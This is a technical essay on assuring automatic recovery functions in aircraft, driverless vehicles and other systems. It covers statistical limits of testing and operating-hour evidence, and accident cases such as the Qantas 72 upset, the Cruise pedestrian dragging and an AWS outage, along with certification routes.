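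Search-based testing uses each result to choose the next test. For the air taxi, a search might vary the strength of a gust and the moment at which a computer fails, and score each run by how close the aircraft came to an obstacle during the recovery. It keeps the runs that came closest, alters them slightly and tries again. Valentin and colleagues note that such methods formed an important part of the safety case for the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

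The search works well when near misses lie close to real failures, because the score then leads it in the right direction. The score would not have led it to the deadlock in Remote Agent. That deadlock occurred only if the two tasks met at the wrong moment, and a run that came within a millisecond of it could look just like any other.

If a search finds nothing, there may still be something to find. Suppose a failure occurs in one out of every 100,000 possible tests. A random set of n tests misses it with probability

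(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

A system that fails on average once in 100,000 tests would have an 89% chance of passing all 11,160 tests that SaFUZZ ran. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 tests, or nine months at the same pace. A guided search might find a failure much sooner, but if it finds none, its tests do not give a failure rate, because it selects dangerous tests rather than typical ones.

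The calculation also assumes that the tests can trigger the failure. None of the three sets of drone tests combined wind with a take-off, so a failure that needs a gust during take-off could not have appeared, however long the program ran. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzing does not guarantee completeness. They plan to add tests for any surprises in later flights, so some failures will first appear in the air.

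## Service records: what operating hours show and how many are needed

Service records include faults that nobody thought to inject in tests, so they are valuable evidence when the possible failures cannot all be listed in advance. But the rates permitted for the worst failures are so low that a system can run perfectly for decades without coming close to showing that it meets them.

### Three divided by the hours

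Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has run for n hours without failing, engineers can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting the chance to 5% gives the limit:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show a rate of one in a billion per hour, the system needs about three billion failure-free hours.

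| Rate to be shown (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so reaching the same limit as with no failures takes over 50% more hours. The fleet column also assumes that every unit runs the same software in similar conditions.

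*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence figure means a system with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

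### Looking for a shortcut

Butler and Finelli published their version of the argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A system that just meets it runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester with one unit would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 units, the wait would still be about 114 years.

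Butler and Finelli then examine ways to get the answer sooner. One is to correct each mistake as it appears and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. They apply this method to published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six corrections. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but the last mistake would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

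Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it can hardly run faster than real time. Testers also have to decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

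Running several separately written versions and letting them vote looks more promising, but the calculated benefit depends entirely on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. The versions in the Knight and Leveson experiment did not fail independently, and a longer test cannot establish independence at the levels needed. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were a thousand times higher, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none.

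Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how a failure-free record should affect somebody who started with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person's probability that the system will survive a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without failure, the person can therefore give the system a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand hours and a 9% chance of surviving the next ten thousand. The person would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion more.

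They also explain why correcting mistakes gives diminishing returns. The mistakes that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Any correction can also introduce a new mistake, possibly a worse one, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

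### What earlier evidence can buy

These calculations leave out everything engineers knew about the system before it began operating. Bayesian statistics lets engineers include that knowledge by first stating how confident they are that the system meets its goal, then updating that confidence as the record grows. But the method normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for such detailed beliefs.

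Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The engineers state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal ε. Of all the beliefs consistent with that statement, the method then uses the most pessimistic, in which a system that misses its goal is only just worse than the rate p that the engineers want to claim. Such a system is the hardest to expose by testing. With no failures, the distance needed for 95% confidence in p works out at

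n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Their example is a driverless car that has to match the death rate of American drivers in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The design goal is a hundredth of that rate.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Without any prior evidence, the 3/n rule gives 275 million miles. Good prior evidence reduces this to a quarter, and weak prior evidence increases it. The last row follows from the same formula. It shows that engineers who are already 95% sure that the car is far better than the claim need no miles on the road, so the argument rests entirely on their reasons for being sure.

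Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, could be verified separately from the car's machine learning. A proof about a monitor and its recovery function could therefore supply the prior confidence, if the proof's assumptions hold on real roads. A developer's record of successful products is weaker support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts with no opinion and sees n products out of n succeed should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. They add that nobody has a convincing way to measure whether a new software product is similar enough to the old ones for even this formula to apply.

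A single death can also undo this benefit. For a slightly stricter claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, 90% prior confidence reduces the requirement to about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to 3.9 billion miles. The pessimistic calculation assumes that a car meeting its goal would be nearly perfect, so one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

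Changing the software weakens the evidence again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing on the same version the claim covers. Zhao and colleagues count miles driven on the old version, but give them less weight the less sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. If the engineers are certain, 69 million miles on the old version are enough. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to another city.

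The record must also show what kind of mistake the system made. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. A log might list four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without recording whether the monitor braked for nothing or failed to brake for a hazard. Salako and Muhammad find that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

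When a system intervenes, for example by braking, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary. Somebody has to work out what would have happened without it, usually with a simulation, and may get it wrong.

### Hours and emergencies

A recovery function is idle nearly all the time. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish a failure rate, which suits a system that is always in control, from a probability of failure on demand, which suits one that acts only in an emergency. A million operating hours without an activation are good evidence that a recovery function rarely activates by mistake, but provide almost no evidence about whether it will work when needed.

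For that, the unit of evidence is the emergency. If a recovery function has succeeded in all of n independent emergencies, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing in the next one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

One success gives a limit of 95%, twelve give 22%, and it takes about 300 to reach 1%.

Real emergencies are rare, and people usually have work to do after the machine has responded:

| System | What triggers recovery | State it reaches | Who takes over |
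|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency autoland | A button, an inactive pilot or lost cabin pressure | Stopped on a runway, engines off | Airport and rescue staff |
| Ground collision avoidance in fighters | A predicted path into the ground | Climbing clear of the terrain | The pilot |
| Spacecraft safe mode | A serious onboard fault | Powered, pointed safely and waiting | Controllers on Earth |
| Driverless metro | A train or track fault | Stopped on the line | Control room and mobile staff |
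| Driverless taxi | A fault or a situation it cannot resolve | Stopped, ideally off the road | Remote and roadside staff |

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland is the closest thing in civil service to the recovery function that a pilotless air taxi would need. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, it was first certified in May 2020, on the Piper M600 SLS, a single-engine turboprop. Once activated, it chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, radios air traffic control and lands. It is now available on more than 15 models. Four of them gained approval in 2026, including two turboprops (the Epic E1000 AX and the Pilatus PC-12 PRO) and the first two twin-engine jets with the system (Embraer's Phenom 300EV and the HondaJet Elite II).

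Approval for one aircraft model does not carry over to the next. Pilatus began delivering the PC-12 PRO with Autoland equipment installed in 2025, but owners could not use it until American and European authorities certified the function separately. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the final certification flights covered the whole sequence from activation to engine shutdown.

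The authorities had to rely on evidence like this because the service record was nearly empty. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported only one real activation as of October 2026. At about one every six years, collecting 300 activations would take nearly two thousand years, although a growing fleet would shorten this.

That activation took place on 20 December 2025, and AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes it in detail. A twin-engine King Air carrying only two pilots was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Because the cabin pressure had fallen too far, the aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically and selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

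Both pilots were conscious and decided to let the system finish. Their company said they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. It also said the crew had to accept all of the emergency systems' help or none of it. The pilots monitored the flight, ready to take control if the system malfunctioned.

Autoland meanwhile broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. Another pilot heard a crew member report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller described the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and told another pilot that the airport was closed. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), also said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

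The landing is good evidence that the whole sequence can work in bad weather, outside a test. It is weaker evidence that the sequence would work with no one in the cockpit, because two pilots were ready to correct any mistake. The known fault was in the pressurization, and none of these accounts mentions trouble with the engines, controls or navigation that Autoland needs. The false report of incapacitation did no apparent harm, but it led controllers to plan as if the crew could not act. The recovery also depended on controllers keeping other aircraft out of the way.

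### Rescues in fighters

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. That is many more saves than Autoland has, because fighter pilots dive towards the ground and black out far more often than business pilots lose cabin pressure.

This record still supports only a modest claim of reliability. If there had been exactly twelve emergencies and the system had succeeded in all of them, its chance of failing in the next could be as high as 22%. It would take about 150 successes in a row to demonstrate, from service alone, the 98% reliability that Hobbs and colleagues give. A list of rescues also leaves out any crash that the system should have prevented but didn't. Counting an event as a rescue means judging that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious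 and harder if the pilot was late pulling up.

Auto GCAS's record is persuasive evidence for its use as a backup, since even a system that worked only four times in five would save lives. After it intervenes, the pilot flies the aircraft home. A pilotless aircraft would need another function to do that, and Auto GCAS's record provides no evidence about that function.

### Waiting for people

Spacecraft have the longest record of recovering alone, but in most cases they only enter safe mode and wait for help. New Horizons, a NASA probe, did so on 4 July 2015, ten days before its planned Pluto flyby. Its main computer became overloaded while preparing for the flyby, so the spacecraft switched to its backup computer and radioed Earth. The round trip for radio signals was about nine hours. Controllers restored normal operations in three days, in time for the flyby.

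Safe mode was a good response the week before the flyby, but a wait of that length during the flyby itself would have lost most of the mission's science. For those days, the team had arranged for the spacecraft to restart after a fault and rejoin its schedule instead of entering safe mode.

Counting safe-mode entries as recoveries also overstates how well spacecraft recover. Each entry shows that the spacecraft detected something, but recovery isn't complete until the mission resumes. For example, MAVEN was in safe mode when NASA lost it.

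Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. Their operating conditions are among the narrowest of any driverless vehicle, because the track is closed to other traffic and many stations have doors along the platform edge. When a train detects a serious fault, it brakes to a stop, and the signalling keeps the next train away. Control-room staff then speak to the passengers and either try to restart the train remotely or send someone to drive it or lead people out.

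A long service record can still leave some possible failures undiscovered. Yokohama's driverless Seaside Line opened in 1989. In June 2019, one of its trains set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and no onboard check prevented the train from moving the wrong way.

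Driverless taxis accumulate experience faster but in much less controlled conditions. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, compared with the 20 million miles of road testing that Zhao and colleagues mentioned in 2020. The 2025 total is approaching the distances in their calculations, but it covers several cities and many software versions, so an assessor would have to discount the earlier miles.

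The record also includes human help. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request help from a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself. Staff go out to cars that cannot continue. The mileage is therefore evidence of how the cars and support staff perform together when the staff receive roughly their usual number of requests.

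### A power cut in San Francisco

On the same Saturday as the Colorado landing, a fire at a substation helped cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut led to so many of these requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

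The trouble came from many cars taking the same precaution at once. Each car's behavior was reasonable on its own, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone and asking for confirmation is sensible when one signal is out.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how sharply this can happen. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once an hour while moving, and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. The cars make about 17 requests a minute, so none waits long. Then a power cut makes each moving car need help every ten minutes. The fleet would make 100 requests a minute if every car kept moving, so the queue grows until about 700 cars are stationary and 300 are moving, and each request waits around 23 minutes. Whatever the numbers, once requests exceed what the staff can answer, cars stop until few enough are moving for the staff to keep up.

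The power cut was a shared cause of failure. There are enough staff as long as cars get into difficulty at different times, but a power cut puts them in difficulty together and blocks the roads that staff would use to reach them. Even if 99% of the 7,000 crossings had gone smoothly, the remaining 1% would have been 70 stopped cars, any of which could have delayed a bus or a fire engine.

Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches as software that had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. One switch reset itself after a fault, and when it returned to service, its messages triggered a bug in the software of neighbouring switches. Those switches reset too, and the resets spread through the network. Resetting was a good way for one switch to recover, but years of service had not shown that resets could spread from switch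 to switch.

A certifier therefore needs a claim about the fleet as well as one about the vehicle. The fleet claim might limit how many cars may be stationary in traffic at once, or how long any of them may block a junction, during specified events such as a power cut or the loss of the mobile network. High mileage provides little evidence for such a claim, because a hundred million miles may include only a few city-wide emergencies.

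Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests for human help in the next power cut, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. It would help less in an earthquake that damaged both the roads and the mobile network, when cars might need more help and be unable to request it.

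## Accident investigations: when the recovery logic caused the danger

Investigators work back from a failure to its causes, so they can find faults that analysts didn't list and testers didn't inject. In the six cases here, equipment meant to detect or correct faults either created the danger or added to it. Four cases involve airliners, one a driverless taxi and one a cloud computing service.

### A failed sensor returns to use

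On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth, Australia, when its displays showed it close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the trouble to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could lose one and carry on. The upset took four years to develop:

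1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave high readings. The unit's software correctly stopped using it.
2. The unit restarted every time someone shut down the aircraft's electrical power and turned it on again. The maintenance computer kept a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed in flight. The software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again for the values it sent to the flight controls.
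4. About a second later, the upset began.

The restarts therefore came between the two failures, and not after both, as in Rushby's account.

The design relied on an excluded sensor staying excluded. Every version of the software contained an error that broke this rule, though in one version other functions happened to suppress it. In December 1998, a revision meant to make workshop repairs easier exposed the error again. From then on, the software could also reinstate a component after a brief fault, which makes sense for a passing disturbance but not for a broken sensor.

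The manufacturers had followed the software guidelines and tested the unit against its requirements. No test combined a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure, because the requirements did not include that combination. Testing the accelerometers alone would have been manageable. If each of the six can fail by reading either zero or high, there are 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 120 ordered pairs of failures, or 240 tests with and without a restart in between. Including the gyroscopes, processors and power supplies would add many more, but the main obstacle was that nobody had thought of the sequence.

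Service experience would not have revealed the error either. After the upset, the manufacturer found records of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, and none of those units had sent out false values. Four successes in four attempts are still compatible with a 53% chance of failure next time.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, then increased thrust because it was receiving a falsely low speed, and he pulled the thrust levers back. The nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. He tried to disconnect the autothrottle, but the switches he used left it armed, so it could engage again. Air traffic controllers helped the crew confirm their altitude and ground speed. When he later tried each autopilot, the aircraft banked and pitched down, so he flew back to Perth by hand. Nobody on board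 was hurt.

The flight control computer limited the upset by comparing the unit's acceleration readings with those from a separate backup unit and moderating extreme values. Analysis during development had suggested that the false outputs this feature guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it. At the time of the upset, airlines could legally fly with the backup unit out of service. Boeing advised against this eight days later.

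Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, use the case to warn about failure masking, in which a system copes with a fault so smoothly that people do not learn of it or see no reason to act. Maintenance staff could read a message about an internal failure in the unit, but the pilots received none. Boeing described replacing the unit at that stage as an economic decision for the airline. Boeing's other aircraft had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777 did not, because its design was supposed to prevent the problem. Johnson and Holloway want people to be able to see how much redundancy is left. They do not argue against redundancy itself, which also helped to limit the upset.

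The FAA immediately made airlines reinstall the old software version, which happened to suppress the error. The manufacturer then wrote a new version and tested it by making several components fail and restarting the unit.

### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the flight control computers had commanded the dive in response to false data from one sensor unit.

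The aircraft had three such units. Each supplied a value for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. This angle rises dangerously before a stall. The computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed markedly from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for the next 1.2 seconds. This dealt well with a single false reading, or spike. But the computers could accept a second spike if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as they stopped using the stored value.

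Unit 1 began sending spikes that it marked as valid data. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

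The captain had already noticed that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating while the other instruments were steady. He flew by the standby instruments, left the autopilot off, and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive. Warnings that the crew could not silence distracted them throughout.

Airbus checked the design in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. These missed the gap because Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. The unit's manufacturer had not identified this failure mode in its own analysis, and the unit's self-tests could not detect it.

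Investigators knew of three occurrences in over 128 million hours of unit operation. The average rate is therefore at most

3 / 128,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or one every 43 million hours. An aircraft with three units would have one about every 14 million flight hours. Only one of the three occurrences caused a dive, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. This gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ dives per hour. The ATSB classified the effect as hazardous, and so judged the weakness to be within the permitted probability, which is of the order of 10⁻⁷. The record supports this only roughly. With one event in 28 million hours, the 95% upper limit is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

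The risk also varied between units. Two of the three occurrences involved the same unit, which had sent spikes on the same aircraft in 2006. The ATSB thought only a few units were likely to be susceptible, so an aircraft carrying one of them faced a much higher risk than average. Restarting a susceptible unit stopped the spikes, so it looked healthy again.

The investigators never identified the trigger. They considered software errors, hardware faults, interference and a strike by a high-energy particle, but could not confirm any of them. Airbus could still prevent a repeat by redesigning how its computers processed the data.

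### The computer in charge of the fuel

On the A340 that ran short of usable fuel in February 2005, two fuel computers each calculated their own health level, and these levels determined which computer was in control. Barnett (2007), in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, found that automatic fuel transfer stopped almost eight hours before the first engine lost power. The computer in control remained so although it could no longer operate the pumps and valves or send data to the warning system.

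Barnett concludes that the other computer's health level was probably lower still because of earlier faults. He could not confirm this, and both computers passed their tests afterwards. EASA (2006) attributed the fuel starvation to a problem in the second computer that produced no warning. On either account, the health level should have fallen when the computer lost the ability to control anything, however well it was still calculating.

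The same fault suppressed all five warnings due between 19:41 and 02:58. The warning computer also ignored a separate low-fuel signal because one fuel computer was still sending data.

European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners. One argument for the difference was that an airliner has at least two pilots to watch the fuel. The FAA proposed a low-fuel warning rule for large aircraft in 1987 but withdrew it in 2002. Crews had also become used to faults in these computers, which appeared on about half of all flights. The usual cause was a mismatch between two internal clocks, and the usual remedy was a reset. Airbus told airlines that no further investigation was needed if the reset worked.

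After the fuel transfer stopped, the pilots displayed the fuel page six times without noticing anything wrong. The total was correct, but the fuel was in the wrong tanks. When a second engine began to lose power, the captain immediately opened the valves connecting the tanks to all the engines. This went against the procedure for a suspected leak, but it saved the engine. The crew then transferred fuel manually, unsure whether the transfer was working because the arrows on their display depended on the faulty computer. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines, with about 23 tonnes of fuel on board.

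### Real motion that looked like bad data

In May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, slowed too much as it levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. It stalled, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, seriously injuring one passenger. During the upset, the pilots lost their main displays for two or three seconds.

*Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the FAA, explains why an aircraft's display computers reset themselves in flight. The computers checked how quickly each value was changing. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated the data as unreliable, reset themselves and ran a self-test for several seconds. But the flight recorder showed that the aircraft really had rolled that fast.

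The designers set the threshold on the assumption that an aircraft would never roll so quickly. That assumption is safe in normal flight, where the check might run for millions of hours without a false alarm. The false alarms are concentrated in the few seconds when an aircraft is out of control and the pilots most need their displays. Airbus said this was the first reported reset during an upset. The check worked as its designers intended, so it would have passed a test against its specification. Finding the problem required someone to consider how the check would affect an aircraft already in trouble.

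NTSB (1997) blamed the crew for letting the speed fall and for poor stall recovery, and listed their misuse of the autothrottle as a factor. The reset did not cause the accident. The crew still had standby instruments and regained control. The NTSB asked for software that would not reset during an upset, and for airlines to warn pilots about the blank displays until it was available.

### A taxi pulls over

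On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. The car stopped for good only after it detected a mismatch in its wheel speeds.

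Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, and a car stopped off the road is the standard example of a safe state. The software relied on the car being able to get there safely. That is least certain after a collision, because the car may have lost track of whatever it hit. Staying still would have left the car in traffic but would not have added to the woman's injuries.

The United States does not require federal approval of an automated driving system before it goes on the road. California had given Cruise a permit based largely on the company's own documents and test record. Driving the cars was unlikely to have exposed the problem. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. Even at one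 such collision per 10 million miles, there would be a 61% chance of covering that distance without one.

The car contacted Cruise's remote staff, but it was already pulling over when they connected. Firefighters freed the woman.

### Automation deletes the plan in use

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies, lost a major database service in its Northern Virginia region. Websites and apps around the world stopped working. The fault was in the automation that maintains the service's network addresses. One program produces plans listing the addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program put those plans into effect. Amazon's own summary of the event gives the sequence:

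1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began applying it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other copy began its routine clean-up and deleted plans that were many generations old, including the one now in use.

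This removed every address for the service in that region and left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any of the copies from applying another plan. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, and they finished more than two and a half hours after the outage began.

Remote Agent's background task had a similar mistake, in which something changed between a check and the action that relied on it. Running three copies of the automation protected Amazon's service if one stopped, but it also let a slow copy interfere with a fast one. No authority had to approve the automation before Amazon used it. Conventional testing might well have missed the error too, since it depended on unlikely timing.

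The outage continued after the database was restored. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to renew its connections to all of them, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited new work and restarted selected machines. Automatic health checks then began failing for new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, and the checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. Engineers eased the problem by switching off automatic failover. Solar Orbiter's designers planned for the same remedy by having the spacecraft's last-chance configuration disable its fault detection system.

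### With nobody to take over

In each case, some or all of the recovery depended on people. The table estimates what would have happened without them.

| Case | Likely result with nobody available | What an automatic recovery would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | The autopilot keeps following false data, with a stall possible | A switch to the backup unit, which was working |
| Airbus A330 | The aircraft has no autopilot and may dive again | A way to exclude a unit that marks false data as valid |
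| Airbus A340 | A second engine stops, and the others use up the fuel they can reach | Control of the valves that does not depend on either fuel computer |
| American 903 | A controller with the same check loses its attitude data in mid-roll | A source of attitude data without that check |
| Cruise taxi | The same as what happened, since the car did not wait for its remote staff | A rule to stay still unless the car can confirm that nobody is underneath |
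| Amazon | The service stays down | A stored set of addresses that the clean-up cannot delete |

After the A340's second engine faltered, the captain found about 2,700 kg of fuel in each wing. At the flight's average consumption of 9,600 kg an hour, the combined 5,400 kg would have lasted 34 minutes. The aircraft could have run out of usable fuel near London with most of its remaining fuel in tanks that could not supply its engines.

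On flight 903, an automatic controller might have prevented the stall by holding the right speed. Once the aircraft was rolling, however, a reset would have been more dangerous with an automatic controller flying than with a pilot who had standby instruments. At 40 degrees per second, an aircraft rolls through 120 degrees in three seconds.

The 777 and the A330 still had the correct data on board, and their pilots mainly helped by working out which instruments to believe. A monitor with its own sensors could do some of this. Overriding the normal procedure or switching off the recovery logic, as the A340's captain and Amazon's engineers did, is harder to automate. A pilotless aircraft could have a higher-level function with the same authority, but that function could also be wrong and would need at least as much scrutiny as the logic it overrides.

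The cases also suggest specific tests. Engineers can inject a fault, let the system recover, restart it and inject another, as the 777 unit's manufacturer eventually did. They can disconnect a computer's outputs and check that its health level falls. They also need to test plausibility limits with data from aircraft that are out of control, and compare every recovery action with doing nothing.

### What accident reports leave out

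Accident reports are a biased sample of recoveries. Suppose a restart routine corrects 9,999 faults out of 10,000 and makes the other one dangerous. Only that one is likely to be investigated, although the routine may have prevented many accidents. These six cases therefore cannot show what share of automatic recoveries go wrong, or whether a system would be safer without them. The four harmless double failures in other 777 units were found only because the manufacturer looked for them.

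Even a thorough investigation can leave the cause uncertain. The A340's fuel computers stored only the last eight faults of a flight, so later faults overwrote the ones that might have explained the first failure. Findings can also change. Investigators went back to flight 903's data after the later crash of American flight 587 and found that flight 903's rudder had moved beyond its designed limits, according to NTSB's *Previous Safety Recommendations Related to the Circumstances of the Flight 903 Accident* (2022).

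Outside aviation, investigators may depend more on the company involved for information. Cruise did not mention in its first reports to the federal road safety regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Amazon published a detailed account of its outage and admitted serious design mistakes, but outsiders cannot check the account against internal records.

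A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. One 777 flight, for example, was upset by false outputs that Boeing's analysis had ruled out. To estimate how often recovery works, though, operators would have to record every activation, including the ones that passengers and crew never noticed.

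## How authorities combine the evidence

Four of the six systems in those investigations had been through aviation certification before they went wrong. Authorities know that no approval can rule out every such mistake, but they still have to decide in advance what mix of analysis, proof, testing and service record is good enough. They differ over how to combine these kinds of evidence.

### Four routes to approval

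Authorities approve most airliner equipment by checking that it complies with development standards. Manufacturers know at the start what they will have to produce, inspectors can check it without redoing the engineering, and foreign authorities can accept the result because they use much the same standards. The safety record of modern airliners also supports this approach. However, it works poorly for trained neural networks. Engineers are supposed to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can trace one of a network's millions of weights to the requirement "recognize a runway". Coverage tests also tell engineers little, because a network's program is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions. A handful of images can exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

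Runtime assurance, as in ASTM's drone standard, avoids this problem by leaving the network unverified, so an authority can approve a novel system by familiar methods. But it requires a recovery function that is simple enough to verify and capable enough to complete the recovery. For the air taxi, that function would have to find somewhere to land and fly there with whatever equipment still worked, which makes it almost a complete autopilot.

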